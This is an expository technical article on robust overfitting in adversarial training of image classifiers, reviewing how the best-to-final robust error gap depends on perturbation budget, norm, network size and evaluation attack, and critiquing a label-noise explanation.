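# When robust overfitting appears in adversarial training: perturbation budget, model size and training length

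## What robust overfitting is and how it is measured

Robust overfitting is overfitting in adversarial training, a standard method for making image classifiers resistant to deliberately altered inputs. Partway through training, the network's error on altered test images stops falling and starts to rise, while its error on altered training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and documented it on four image datasets. It was unexpected because in ordinary training, practitioners train large networks for as long as they can, often to zero training error, and test performance seldom suffers.

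A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a ship can mislabel it after pixel changes that a person would not notice, if each change goes in a direction that makes an error more likely. Images altered this way are usually called adversarial examples. In adversarial training, an attack alters the current batch of training images before each weight update to fool the current network, and the network then trains on the altered images with their original labels.

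### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation added to the image. The loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the limit ε that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this highest loss small on average.

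Solving the inner problem exactly at every training step is infeasible for a large network, so the trainer uses an approximate attack to find a perturbed image, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights at that image. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, so they rely on empirical evidence that the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily when they trained this way.

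The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single entry of the image. An image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software usually divides these by 255 before passing them to the network. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, independently of the others. An image in CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research, has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 such values. Some papers write the same budget as 8, and others use the nearly identical 0.031.

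The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD (a slightly odd name, since the attack climbs the loss). It repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size α in that direction, then clips any perturbation that exceeds the budget back to the limit, which is called "projection".

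Suppose a colour value in the original image is 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget, say +7, so the network receives 127. If the gradient at this value is +0.003, the attack uses only its sign and adds 2, making the perturbation +9. That exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it to +8, and the value ends the step at 128. If the gradient were negative, the perturbation would become +5, which is within the budget, and the value would be 125. Implementations also keep the result a valid image, a step that *SORA* (2026), a paper on computationally efficient attacks for adversarial training, describes explicitly. For example, a perturbation of +4 is within the budget, but it would raise a value of 252 to 256, so the result is clipped to the maximum of 255.

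The attack does this for all 3,072 values at once, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. Ten steps of size 2 can move a value 20 levels, and the two ends of the budget are only 16 levels apart, so a value can reach either end from any starting point. With N attack steps, adversarial training typically runs about N times slower than ordinary training, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020).

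### The reference experiment

Most later work compares its results with a run by Rice and colleagues that replicates the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. They trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and width factor 10 (ten times the channels of the basic version) against a 10-step PGD attack with step size 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images and weight decay of 5·10⁻⁴. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

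There is no sign of overfitting in the first hundred epochs. Robust test error (the share of test images that the network misclassifies under attack) drops to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rises by 8.2 percentage points over the second half of training, ending at 51.4%. Error on clean (unaltered) test images falls slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Monitoring only clean accuracy and training loss would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

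The same paper has ℓ∞ results at the same budget for SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, and for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images the same size as those in CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise | Clean test error, most robust checkpoint → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, width factor 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% → 13.4% |
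| SVHN | PreAct ResNet-18 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% → 45.9% |

These rows show that the effect is not limited to one dataset. They can't be used to compare its severity across datasets, because the networks differ too, and the PreAct ResNet-18 is much smaller than the Wide ResNet. Training on SVHN also started at a lower learning rate, 0.01, and the rise began before any cut in that rate. The effect therefore doesn't require a cut, although on both CIFAR datasets it begins just after one. The paper's ImageNet figures show far larger rises, but they come from a different kind of experiment. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) reproduced the CIFAR-10 timing in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, where a PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs reached its best robust test accuracy at epoch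 108.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on held-out data. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on the rest, and used the held-out images to choose the checkpoint. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint. Other standard remedies did worse when training ran to the end, even at their best settings. Robust test error finished at 55.2% with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights and 53.0% with an ℓ1 penalty. It was 48.8% with cutout, which masks a patch of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

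TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a modified loss, had a reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally saw as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on using an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to convergence, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and evaluated with the same kind of attack on the same architecture, reached 42.3%, so the apparent advantage of TRADES was largely due to when each run stopped.

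### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Write E_test(t) for robust test error after epoch t, E_train(t) for robust training error, and T for the last epoch. The best-to-final gap is

$$E_{\text{test}}(T) - \min_{t \le T} E_{\text{test}}(t),$$

the amount that robust test error has risen from its lowest point by the end of training. It is 8.2 points in the reference run. The robust generalization gap at epoch t is

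$$E_{\text{test}}(t) - E_{\text{train}}(t),$$

the difference between test and training error under attack at the same moment. Robust overfitting in the sense of Rice and colleagues, a rise in test error while training error falls, shows up in the best-to-final gap. The robust generalization gap can be large without any such rise. Two invented runs with identical training curves make the point:

| Epoch | Robust training error, both runs | Robust test error, run A | Robust test error, run B |
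|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| 150 | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| 200 | 12% | 53% | 53% |

Both runs finish with a robust generalization gap of 41 points, and their final checkpoints look the same on every measure in the table. Run A has a best-to-final gap of 8 points, while run B has none because its test error fell throughout training. Run B has therefore not overfitted if overfitting is defined by the best-to-final gap, but it has overfitted exactly as much as run A if it is defined by the generalization gap. Much of the disagreement over whether robust overfitting "vanishes" with a small budget, a narrow network or more data arises because authors use different definitions.

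A best-to-final gap of zero also doesn't mean that the network is good. Early stopping would give run A a network with 45% robust error, 8 points lower than run B's best. A change to the training recipe can close the gap by raising the lowest error as well as by reducing the final error, so reporting the gap without both error levels leaves out what matters most to a user.

### Interpolation and double descent

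Two further terms, interpolation and double descent, come from research on ordinary training. A network interpolates when it fits its training set with close to zero error. Robust interpolation means doing so on the perturbed training images, which is harder. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again. Width-wise double descent occurs as network size increases. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes how test error first improves with added parameters, worsens as the network gains the capacity to overfit, and can improve again beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which training performance becomes perfect. Epoch-wise double descent occurs as a network of fixed size trains for longer. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) shows this in ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, where convolutional networks above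 a certain width went through the full fall, rise and fall, while narrower ones failed to bring their test error down within 4,000 epochs.

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed in 2019 that model-wise and epoch-wise double descent are one phenomenon. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) summarises their hypothesis that longer training raises a network's "effective model complexity" much as extra parameters do. Robust overfitting does not fit this hypothesis neatly, since Rice and colleagues found that wider networks lowered robust test error while longer training raised it. Epoch-wise double descent also means that if test error is still rising at the end of a 200-epoch run, the curve cannot show whether the error would fall again with more training.

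### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Multi-step attacks take a lot of computation, so many researchers have tried training against single-step attacks instead. One such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every colour value by the full budget. Networks trained this way can lose all their accuracy against multi-step attacks, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. They trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack. When the training perturbation started from zero, the network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Starting from a random perturbation raised accuracy under attack to 44.01%, but it fell back to zero when the step was twice the budget.

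Catastrophic overfitting happens within a couple of epochs. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against 10-step PGD dropped suddenly around epoch 13, while accuracy against FGSM itself jumped. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to gradient masking. The network changes until its gradient no longer points towards damaging perturbations, so a one-step attack misses them although they still exist. Wong and colleagues observe that FGSM from a zero start only produces changes of −ε, 0 or +ε, and they argue that the network becomes robust at just those values. When they ran PGD against a collapsed network, its perturbations tended to lie between those values.

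Catastrophic overfitting can be detected on the training images by using a stronger attack than the one used in training, and a single batch is enough. Robust overfitting occurs under the training attack itself and can be detected only on held-out images. The same training method can produce either. When Rice and colleagues trained with randomly started FGSM on their usual schedule, a step size of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training.

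### What the error figures can bear

The "best" error in most tables is the lowest value on the test set, which makes it slightly optimistic. The held-out experiment above suggests a bias of about 0.2 points. Noise can also create a small gap between best and final error. Rice and colleagues compare the minimum over the whole run with a final figure averaged over the last five epochs, and the minimum of many noisy readings lies below their average even when the underlying error is constant. The spread of the final figure in the reference run is 0.41 points. If noise of that size were independent from epoch to epoch and normally distributed, the lowest of 50 readings from a flat curve would be about 0.9 points below the mean. Noise could therefore explain a gap of one point, but not one of 8.2 points.

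Error levels also depend on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD with a fixed step size can overstate robustness by much more than these differences. Their alternative, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest damaging perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench had ranked more than 120 models by it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

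AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model from the reported 28.1% to 18.95%. The resulting robust error of about 81% is higher than the 78.6% measured with PGD for the same paper's fully overfitted network. The gap between the best and final checkpoints is therefore meaningful only when every checkpoint is evaluated with the same attack, and error levels from papers that use different attacks are not comparable even when the dataset and perturbation budget match. Determining whether the gap stays the same size under a stronger attack requires AutoAttack results for both the best and final checkpoints.

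Many published curves come from a single training run. The ± figures of Rice and colleagues describe variation over the last five epochs of one run, not variation between random seeds. Wong and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 results over three seeds. On MNIST, they trained an older single-step method with ten seeds, and its robust accuracy varied widely, with a mean of 34.58% and a standard deviation of 36 points. PGD training is presumably much steadier, but a difference of a point or two between two single runs, at two budgets or two widths, is still weak evidence for a trend.

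## How the gap changes with the perturbation budget

When the perturbation budget is zero, adversarial training is ordinary training, in which extra epochs seldom hurt test accuracy. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust test accuracy falls by about eight points after its peak. Three groups have trained networks at budgets in between, and all found that the decline is worse at larger budgets, at least up to 8/255. They disagree about whether it disappears at the smallest ones. The few results above 8/255 show a somewhat smaller decline.

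### Budgets from 0 to 10/255

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, ran the widest of these sweeps. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (in units of 1/255) and tested each network against an attack at its training budget. Their standard recipe has the same length and learning-rate schedule as the reference run of Rice and colleagues. They saw no robust overfitting at small budgets but called it "a dominant phenomenon" at large ones.

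They then repeated the sweep in four other settings. Two used the same network on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and one used a larger network, a 34-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10, on CIFAR-10. The last used ℓ2 perturbations, with budgets from 0 to 160/255 limiting the total size of the change to an image. The pattern was the same in all four, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on one dataset or one architecture.

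Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, also report that robust overfitting does not occur when the perturbation budget is small, and argue from this that the original labels suit perturbed images less well as the budget grows. Wei and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and also found a more severe decline at larger budgets, but they describe the effect at 2/255 as "relatively less pronounced" rather than absent.

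All three groups published their sweeps as curves of accuracy over epochs, without a table of best and final values at each budget. None names a threshold, and Yu and colleagues do not say whether 4/255 and 6/255 count as small or large. The onset on CIFAR-10 can therefore only be placed somewhere below 8/255, with 2/255 in dispute.

The dispute about 2/255 is probably a matter of wording. Yu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used the same architecture, dataset, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule, so their curves should look much alike. A plot that includes ordinary training covers accuracies from about 40% to above 90%, and a decline of half a point looks flat on that scale. Noise alone can also produce a best-to-final gap of up to about a point, based on the earlier estimate for the reference run, so a small gap measured at 2/255 might not be real.

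Smooth growth is also easy to mistake for a threshold. If the gap grew with the square of the budget and reached 7.9 points at 8/255, it would be 0.5 points at 2/255, 2.0 at 4/255 and 4.4 at 6/255, and someone reading the curves by eye would place the onset near 4/255. Growth in direct proportion to ε would give 2.0 points at 2/255, which should be visible on a plot. The reports of no decline at small budgets therefore count against proportional growth, but they do not show that the gap is exactly zero below some value of ε, so it is safer to say that the gap shrinks until it is too small to measure. A firmer answer would need best and final accuracy at 1/255 and 2/255, averaged over several random seeds, with the best checkpoint chosen on held-out images.

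Two details of the set-ups matter particularly at small budgets. The runs of Yu and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues lasted 200 epochs, so they would not show a decline that starts after that at a small budget. The attack's step size should also shrink with the budget. Wei and colleagues used a quarter of ε. Yu and colleagues report a step of 2/255 for their 8/255 runs but do not say whether they scaled it for the others. If they did not, every update at a budget of 1/255 would push a colour value to one end of its allowed range, making the attack cruder.

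### How large the gap is at 8/255

At 8/255, the size of the gap depends on the attack used for testing. Yu and colleagues averaged five runs of their PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD, robust test accuracy fell from 52.29% at its best to 44.43% at the end of training, a gap of 7.9 points. Under AutoAttack, it fell from 47.99% to 42.08%, a gap of 5.9 points.

Dong and colleagues obtained nearly identical results with a ResNet-18. Their gap was 7.7 points under 10-step PGD, 8.5 under 1,000-step PGD and 5.9 under AutoAttack. Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 therefore also appears under stronger attacks, but PGD overstates it by about two points. Yu and colleagues' best checkpoint is 4.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, while their final checkpoint is only 2.4 points less accurate, so some of the robustness that seems to be lost under PGD is robustness the best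 checkpoint never had.

On SVHN, however, Dong and colleagues measured a larger gap under AutoAttack (8.4 points) than under 10-step PGD (7.5 points). Changing the attack can therefore widen or narrow the gap by as much as a moderate change in ε might.

### The robust generalization gap is already large at 2/255

Results at small budgets look quite different when measured by the robust generalization gap instead of the best-to-final gap. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks with budgets ε from 0 to 8/255, using a 10-step PGD attack with a step size of ε/4. The robust generalization gap was already large at 2/255 and widened as ε increased, as does the theoretical upper bound they derive for it.

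This does not contradict the finding that test accuracy barely declines at small budgets. Write G for the robust generalization gap. Since test error is training error plus G, the changes between any two checkpoints satisfy

$$\Delta E_{\text{test}} = \Delta E_{\text{train}} + \Delta G.$$

Robust test error rises only if G grows by more than robust training error falls. Suppose training error falls by 20 points between epoch 100 and epoch 200. Test error then falls by 2 points if G grows by 18, but rises by 8 points if G grows by 28. The gap grows substantially in both cases, but only the second shows robust overfitting. The sweeps suggest that training at 2/255 is close to the first case and training at 8/255 is close to the second.

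Wang and colleagues' curves for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) show the same separation within a single run. The robust generalization gap grows throughout training, but robust test accuracy rises for the first 100 epochs, half of the run, and starts to fall only when the learning rate drops.

If overfitting is defined by the robust generalization gap, a perturbation budget of 2/255 is enough to cause it, although stopping training early hardly matters at that budget. Wang and colleagues used a stepped learning rate in some experiments and a constant rate of 0.01 in others, and their description doesn't make clear which they used to compare budgets. The choice could affect the size of the gap at each budget, but it is less likely to reverse the order.

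### Budgets above 8/255

Wei and colleagues found that a larger budget does not always make robust overfitting worse, because the decline at 16/255 was mild. They trained on CIFAR-10 at 8, 12 and 16/255 and recorded robust test accuracy at epoch 10, at the best checkpoint and at the end. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

| Training budget | Epoch 10 | Best | Final | Best-to-final gap, points | Gap as a share of best accuracy |
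|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that very large budgets mitigate robust overfitting, and cite two earlier papers that observed the same thing. The gap does shrink when measured in points. But it differs by only 0.7 points between 8/255 and 12/255, which could be noise, since the figures are reported without any measure of spread. The drop to 3.2 points at 16/255 is larger.

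Whether this amounts to less overfitting depends on whether the loss is measured in absolute or relative terms. A network with 31% robust accuracy has fewer points to lose than one with 48%. As a share of the best accuracy, the loss is about the same at all three budgets. The result is similar after allowing for guessing. A network that gave every image the same label would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images under any attack. Of their best accuracy above that level, the networks lose 14%, 16% and 15%. In relative terms, then, robust overfitting seems to level off above 8/255 instead of shrinking.

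The loss in points may be smaller because the network can no longer fit the training set. If perturbations of 16/255 keep robust training error high, the network memorises less and test error should rise less. Testing this would require robust training accuracy at the end of each run, which Wei and colleagues do not report for 12/255 and 16/255. Their own explanation is that the network learns fewer features shared between classes at large budgets, so it has fewer to lose later. Both explanations predict a smaller decline, so the accuracies in the table cannot distinguish between them.

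A large network can fit the training images at 8/255. Dong and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10 at that budget, without explicit regularization, and it reached almost 100% robust accuracy on those images. It is unknown whether the much smaller ResNet-18 could come close to that at 16/255. By epoch 10, its test accuracy had already reached 76% or 77% of its eventual best at each budget, so there is no sign that the harder task slows learning disproportionately.

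Wei and colleagues do not state which attack they used for this comparison, but their accuracies at 8/255 are close to the AutoAttack results of Yu and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues, and well below the PGD results in those two papers. Wei and colleagues' 5.3-point gap should therefore be compared with the 5.9-point AutoAttack gap in those papers. Comparing it with the PGD gaps of 7.7 or 7.9 points would make robust overfitting at 8/255 look much weaker in their runs.

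Yu and colleagues' 10/255 run is the only other one here above the usual budget, and it falls in the range where they found robust overfitting dominant. The results suggest that the gap in points stops growing around 8/255 to 12/255. The evidence so far comes from one dataset, and the results for the two largest budgets come from one set of runs.

### The same networks with ℓ2 budgets

An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. Rice and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18s at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, with ten PGD steps of 15/255. Robust test error rose by 1.2 points on SVHN (from 25.2% to 26.4%), 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 (from 28.4% to 31.1%) and 5.7 points on CIFAR-100 (from 56.8% to 62.5%). In their ℓ∞ experiments at 8/255, the gaps were larger, at 6.6, 8.2 and 6.7 points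 respectively.

On SVHN, noise could account for about half of the 1.2-point gap, by the estimate used for the reference run, because the final error varied by 0.27 points over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the 8.2-point gap for ℓ∞ and the 2.7-point gap for ℓ2 reflects the network as well as the norm, because Rice and colleagues used a Wide ResNet for the ℓ∞ run and the smaller PreAct ResNet-18 for the ℓ2 run.

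Yu and colleagues removed this second problem by training the same networks under both norms. The table gives the networks' robust test accuracy under 20-step PGD, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | ℓ∞ at 8/255, best → final | Gap | ℓ2 at 128/255, best → final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 52.29% → 44.43% | 7.86 | 69.27% → 65.86% | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 55.57% → 47.37% | 8.20 | 71.57% → 69.99% | 1.58 |
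| SVHN | PreAct ResNet-18 | 52.88% → 45.29% | 7.59 | 66.68% → 64.75% | 1.93 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 55.72% → 50.44% | 5.28 | 67.29% → 65.18% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 28.01% → 20.39% | 7.62 | 41.38% → 35.34% | 6.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 30.74% → 24.89% | 5.85 | 44.12% → 41.29% | 2.83 |

The ℓ2 gap is smaller than the ℓ∞ gap in all six rows, including under AutoAttack, where the ℓ2 gaps range from 1.4 to 4.4 points and the ℓ∞ gaps from 3.9 to 6.0. For the PreAct ResNet-18, the ℓ2 results agree well with those of Rice and colleagues, with the smallest gap on SVHN and the largest on CIFAR-100.

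It would be wrong to infer that ℓ2 training is inherently less prone to robust overfitting, because the two budgets are not equally severe. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image by the full 8 levels, reaching a corner of the allowed region. The ℓ2 length of that perturbation is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx \frac{443}{255},$$

about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255. An ℓ2 attacker who spread 128/255 evenly over the image could move each value by only about 2.3 levels. Alternatively, the attacker could move 256 of the values by 8 levels each, which is one value in twelve, or a single value by 128 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget would forbid. Neither budget contains the other, but for an attack that alters the whole image the ℓ2 limit is far tighter.

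The accuracies in the table also suggest that much of the contrast between norms is another contrast between a small budget and a large one. At its best checkpoint, the PreAct ResNet-18 classifies 69% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the ℓ2 attack and 52% under the ℓ∞ attack. The even-spread figure of 2.3 levels probably understates the strength of the ℓ2 attack, though, because the 3.4-point gap is larger than expected from the ℓ∞ sweeps near 2/255. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on the values that matter most. A fair test of the norm itself would use budgets that give the same best robust accuracy under both norms. The ℓ2 sweep of Yu and colleagues stops at 160/255, only slightly above the budget in the table.

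Whether a budget is small or large depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the PreAct ResNet-18 loses 6.0 points under ℓ2, not far from the 7.6 it loses under ℓ∞. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which may make the same perturbation harder to handle. It was also the only one of the three datasets where Rice and colleagues saw plain PGD training under ℓ2 eventually harm clean accuracy. Error on unaltered test images rose from 37.5% at the most robust checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training.

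### Training and test budgets change together

Yu and colleagues tested each network at the budget it was trained on. Wei and colleagues appear to have done the same, since their best accuracy drops steeply as ε rises. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 therefore strengthens both the perturbations in training and the attack in the test, so a larger gap at 8/255 could come from either.

The gap between the most robust checkpoint and the final one depends heavily on the test budget. Testing on unaltered images is equivalent to testing at ε = 0. For the PreAct ResNet-18 that Yu and colleagues trained at 8/255, this clean accuracy rose from 82.1% at the most robust checkpoint to 84.7% at the end, while accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 fell by 7.9 points. Dong and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise by 1.1 points while accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by 7.7. The final network is more accurate without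 an attack and less accurate under a strong one, so the two checkpoints must be about equally accurate at some test budget between 0 and 8/255. Below that budget, a network trained at 8/255 would show no robust overfitting.

Some of the growth in the published sweeps may therefore come from the harder test alone. Separating the effect of the training budget from that of the test budget would require testing each network at several budgets. If networks trained at 8/255 still declined when tested at 2/255, and networks trained at 2/255 did not, the training budget would be responsible. If both kinds of network declined only under the stronger attack, the growth would mainly come from the test. A network trained at 2/255 would probably have low accuracy against an 8/255 attack from the start, so its decline would have to be judged relative to that level.

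Such a grid would also be useful in practice, because training and testing at the same budget is not necessarily best. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a form of robust training that limits the average perturbation over the whole dataset instead of the perturbation of each image. They prove that, with high probability, the loss on test images perturbed by up to ε is no higher than a training loss computed at a larger budget, plus an allowance for sampling error. They conclude that robustness at ε typically requires training at more than ε. None of these sweeps shows how much robustness to attacks of 8/255 a model trained at 10/255 would lose late in training.

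## Why a larger budget could cause overfitting

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why robust overfitting grows with the perturbation budget. A stronger perturbation may make more of the copied labels wrong, or it may make a fully confident label unsuitable for images that are already hard to classify. The overfitting may also come from training images that the network has learned to fit too easily, or from the loss of visual features that several classes share. Each group of researchers already knew from its own curves or from earlier papers that the gap grows with ε, so predicting that growth is only weak evidence for an explanation. Experiments that change the labels, the images or the make-up of the training set are more informative.

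### Labels that no longer match the image

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training creates wrong labels even when the original dataset has none. (They are a separate group from Dong, Xu and colleagues, who wrote *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*.) They treat the true label of an image as a probability distribution. For example, a blurred photograph might be a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. The class recorded in the dataset is a single draw from that distribution.

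An attack on this photograph lowers the probability of the recorded class, say from 0.7 to 0.6, but adversarial training copies the old label to the perturbed image. The labels of the perturbed images therefore follow the old distribution instead of the new one, a mismatch called implicit label noise.

Even a small shift in the label distribution can create enough label noise to matter. If 100 nearly identical images are certainly ships before the attack, and each is a ship with probability 0.9 afterward, about ten labels drawn from the new distribution would be for another class. All 100 images keep the label "ship", so the noise rate is about 10%. The attack shifts every image in the training set, whereas in ordinary datasets only some images have wrong labels.

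Dong, Liu and Shang turn this into a lower bound on the noise rate. With probability at least 1 − β,

$$p_e \ge T_1 - T_2 - T_3, \qquad T_1 = \frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m\,\varepsilon}{2L}, \quad T_2 = \frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4}, \quad T_3 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

Write f(x) for the true probability of the recorded class at image x. The symbols then mean:

- p_e is the noise rate, the share of perturbed training images whose copied label differs from a true label.
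- ε is the size of the perturbation, which here is a single step against the gradient of f.
- q is the data quality, the average of f over the unaltered training images. It is 1 if every image is unambiguous.
- L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much f can change per unit of distance near an image.
- σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of f within the budget (the extreme eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives).
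- N is the number of training images.

The first term measures how far the attack can push f down. An image with f below 1 lies at least (1 − f)/L away from the nearest image with f = 1. The slope of f is zero at that nearest image and, by assumption, grows by at least σ_m per unit of distance from it. The slope at the original image is therefore at least (1 − f)σ_m/L. Ambiguous images thus lie on steeper slopes, and the same perturbation shifts their labels more. The second term allows for the slope flattening during the perturbation, and the third accounts for the randomness of a finite sample.

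Suppose q = 0.6, L = 1, σ_m = 1 and σ_M = 1.25, in arbitrary units of distance. With N = 50,000 images and β = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.6 percentage points. The bound then changes with ε as follows:

| ε | First term | Second term | Guaranteed noise after the sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.16 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.32 | 6.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.48 | 9.6% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
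| 0.64 | 12.8% | 12.8% | none |

The bound peaks where its derivative with respect to ε is zero, at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{L\,\sigma_M},$$

which is 0.32 in the example. At twice that budget the first two terms cancel. Dong, Liu and Shang describe the noise as proportional to the perturbation radius, but that follows only for budgets well below the peak, where the second term is negligible. Past the peak, the noise itself may still be growing, since a falling lower bound only means that the argument guarantees less. The bound therefore can't explain why the decline in robust accuracy was milder at 16/255 than at 8/255.

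### Weak points in the bound

A more basic problem is that the curvature assumption contradicts the proof. The theorem requires σ_m to be positive, so f must curve upward in every direction. But the proof measures the slope from a peak of f, where f can't curve upward. One repair is to assume instead that, between the image and the peak, f curves downward in every direction by at least σ_m. The slope then grows as the proof requires, and it keeps getting steeper as the attack moves away from the peak. This makes the second term unnecessary, and the bound rises with ε for as long as f keeps that shape. But even this assumption covers every combination of changes to an image's 3,072 colour values, including changes that have nothing to do with the class.

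The formula above is for ℓ2 budgets. For ℓ∞ budgets, Dong, Liu and Shang multiply the second term by √d in their appendix, where d is the number of colour values. This factor is about 55, but the term contains a squared length, so the factor should apparently be d, or 3,072. Either factor would move the peak to a much smaller budget. They do not estimate L, σ_m or σ_M for real images, so we cannot tell whether 8/255 is above or below the peak.

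The attack follows the gradient of the trained network because nobody knows the true probabilities. A second theorem covers this case by subtracting the largest possible difference between the network's predictions and the true distribution from its lower bound on the noise. With ten classes, it subtracts at least 2.8L_θ per unit of ε, where L_θ is the limit on how fast the network's predictions can change. The positive part of the bound is at most 0.5L_θ, because it is half of a lower bound on a slope that is at most L_θ. The bound is therefore negative at every budget, so the theorem does not guarantee any noise for a real network. The mathematics makes the idea plausible, but evidence for it has to come from experiments.

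### Testing the label-noise account

If wrong labels cause the overfitting, it should appear even without an attack that adapts to the network. Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using an already robust network, and kept the original labels. They ran ordinary training on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs, with a 28-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 5 and a constant learning rate. Test error fell and then rose markedly when the perturbations were relatively large, such as 16/255, but it did not rise after its low point when they trained on the same number of unaltered images.

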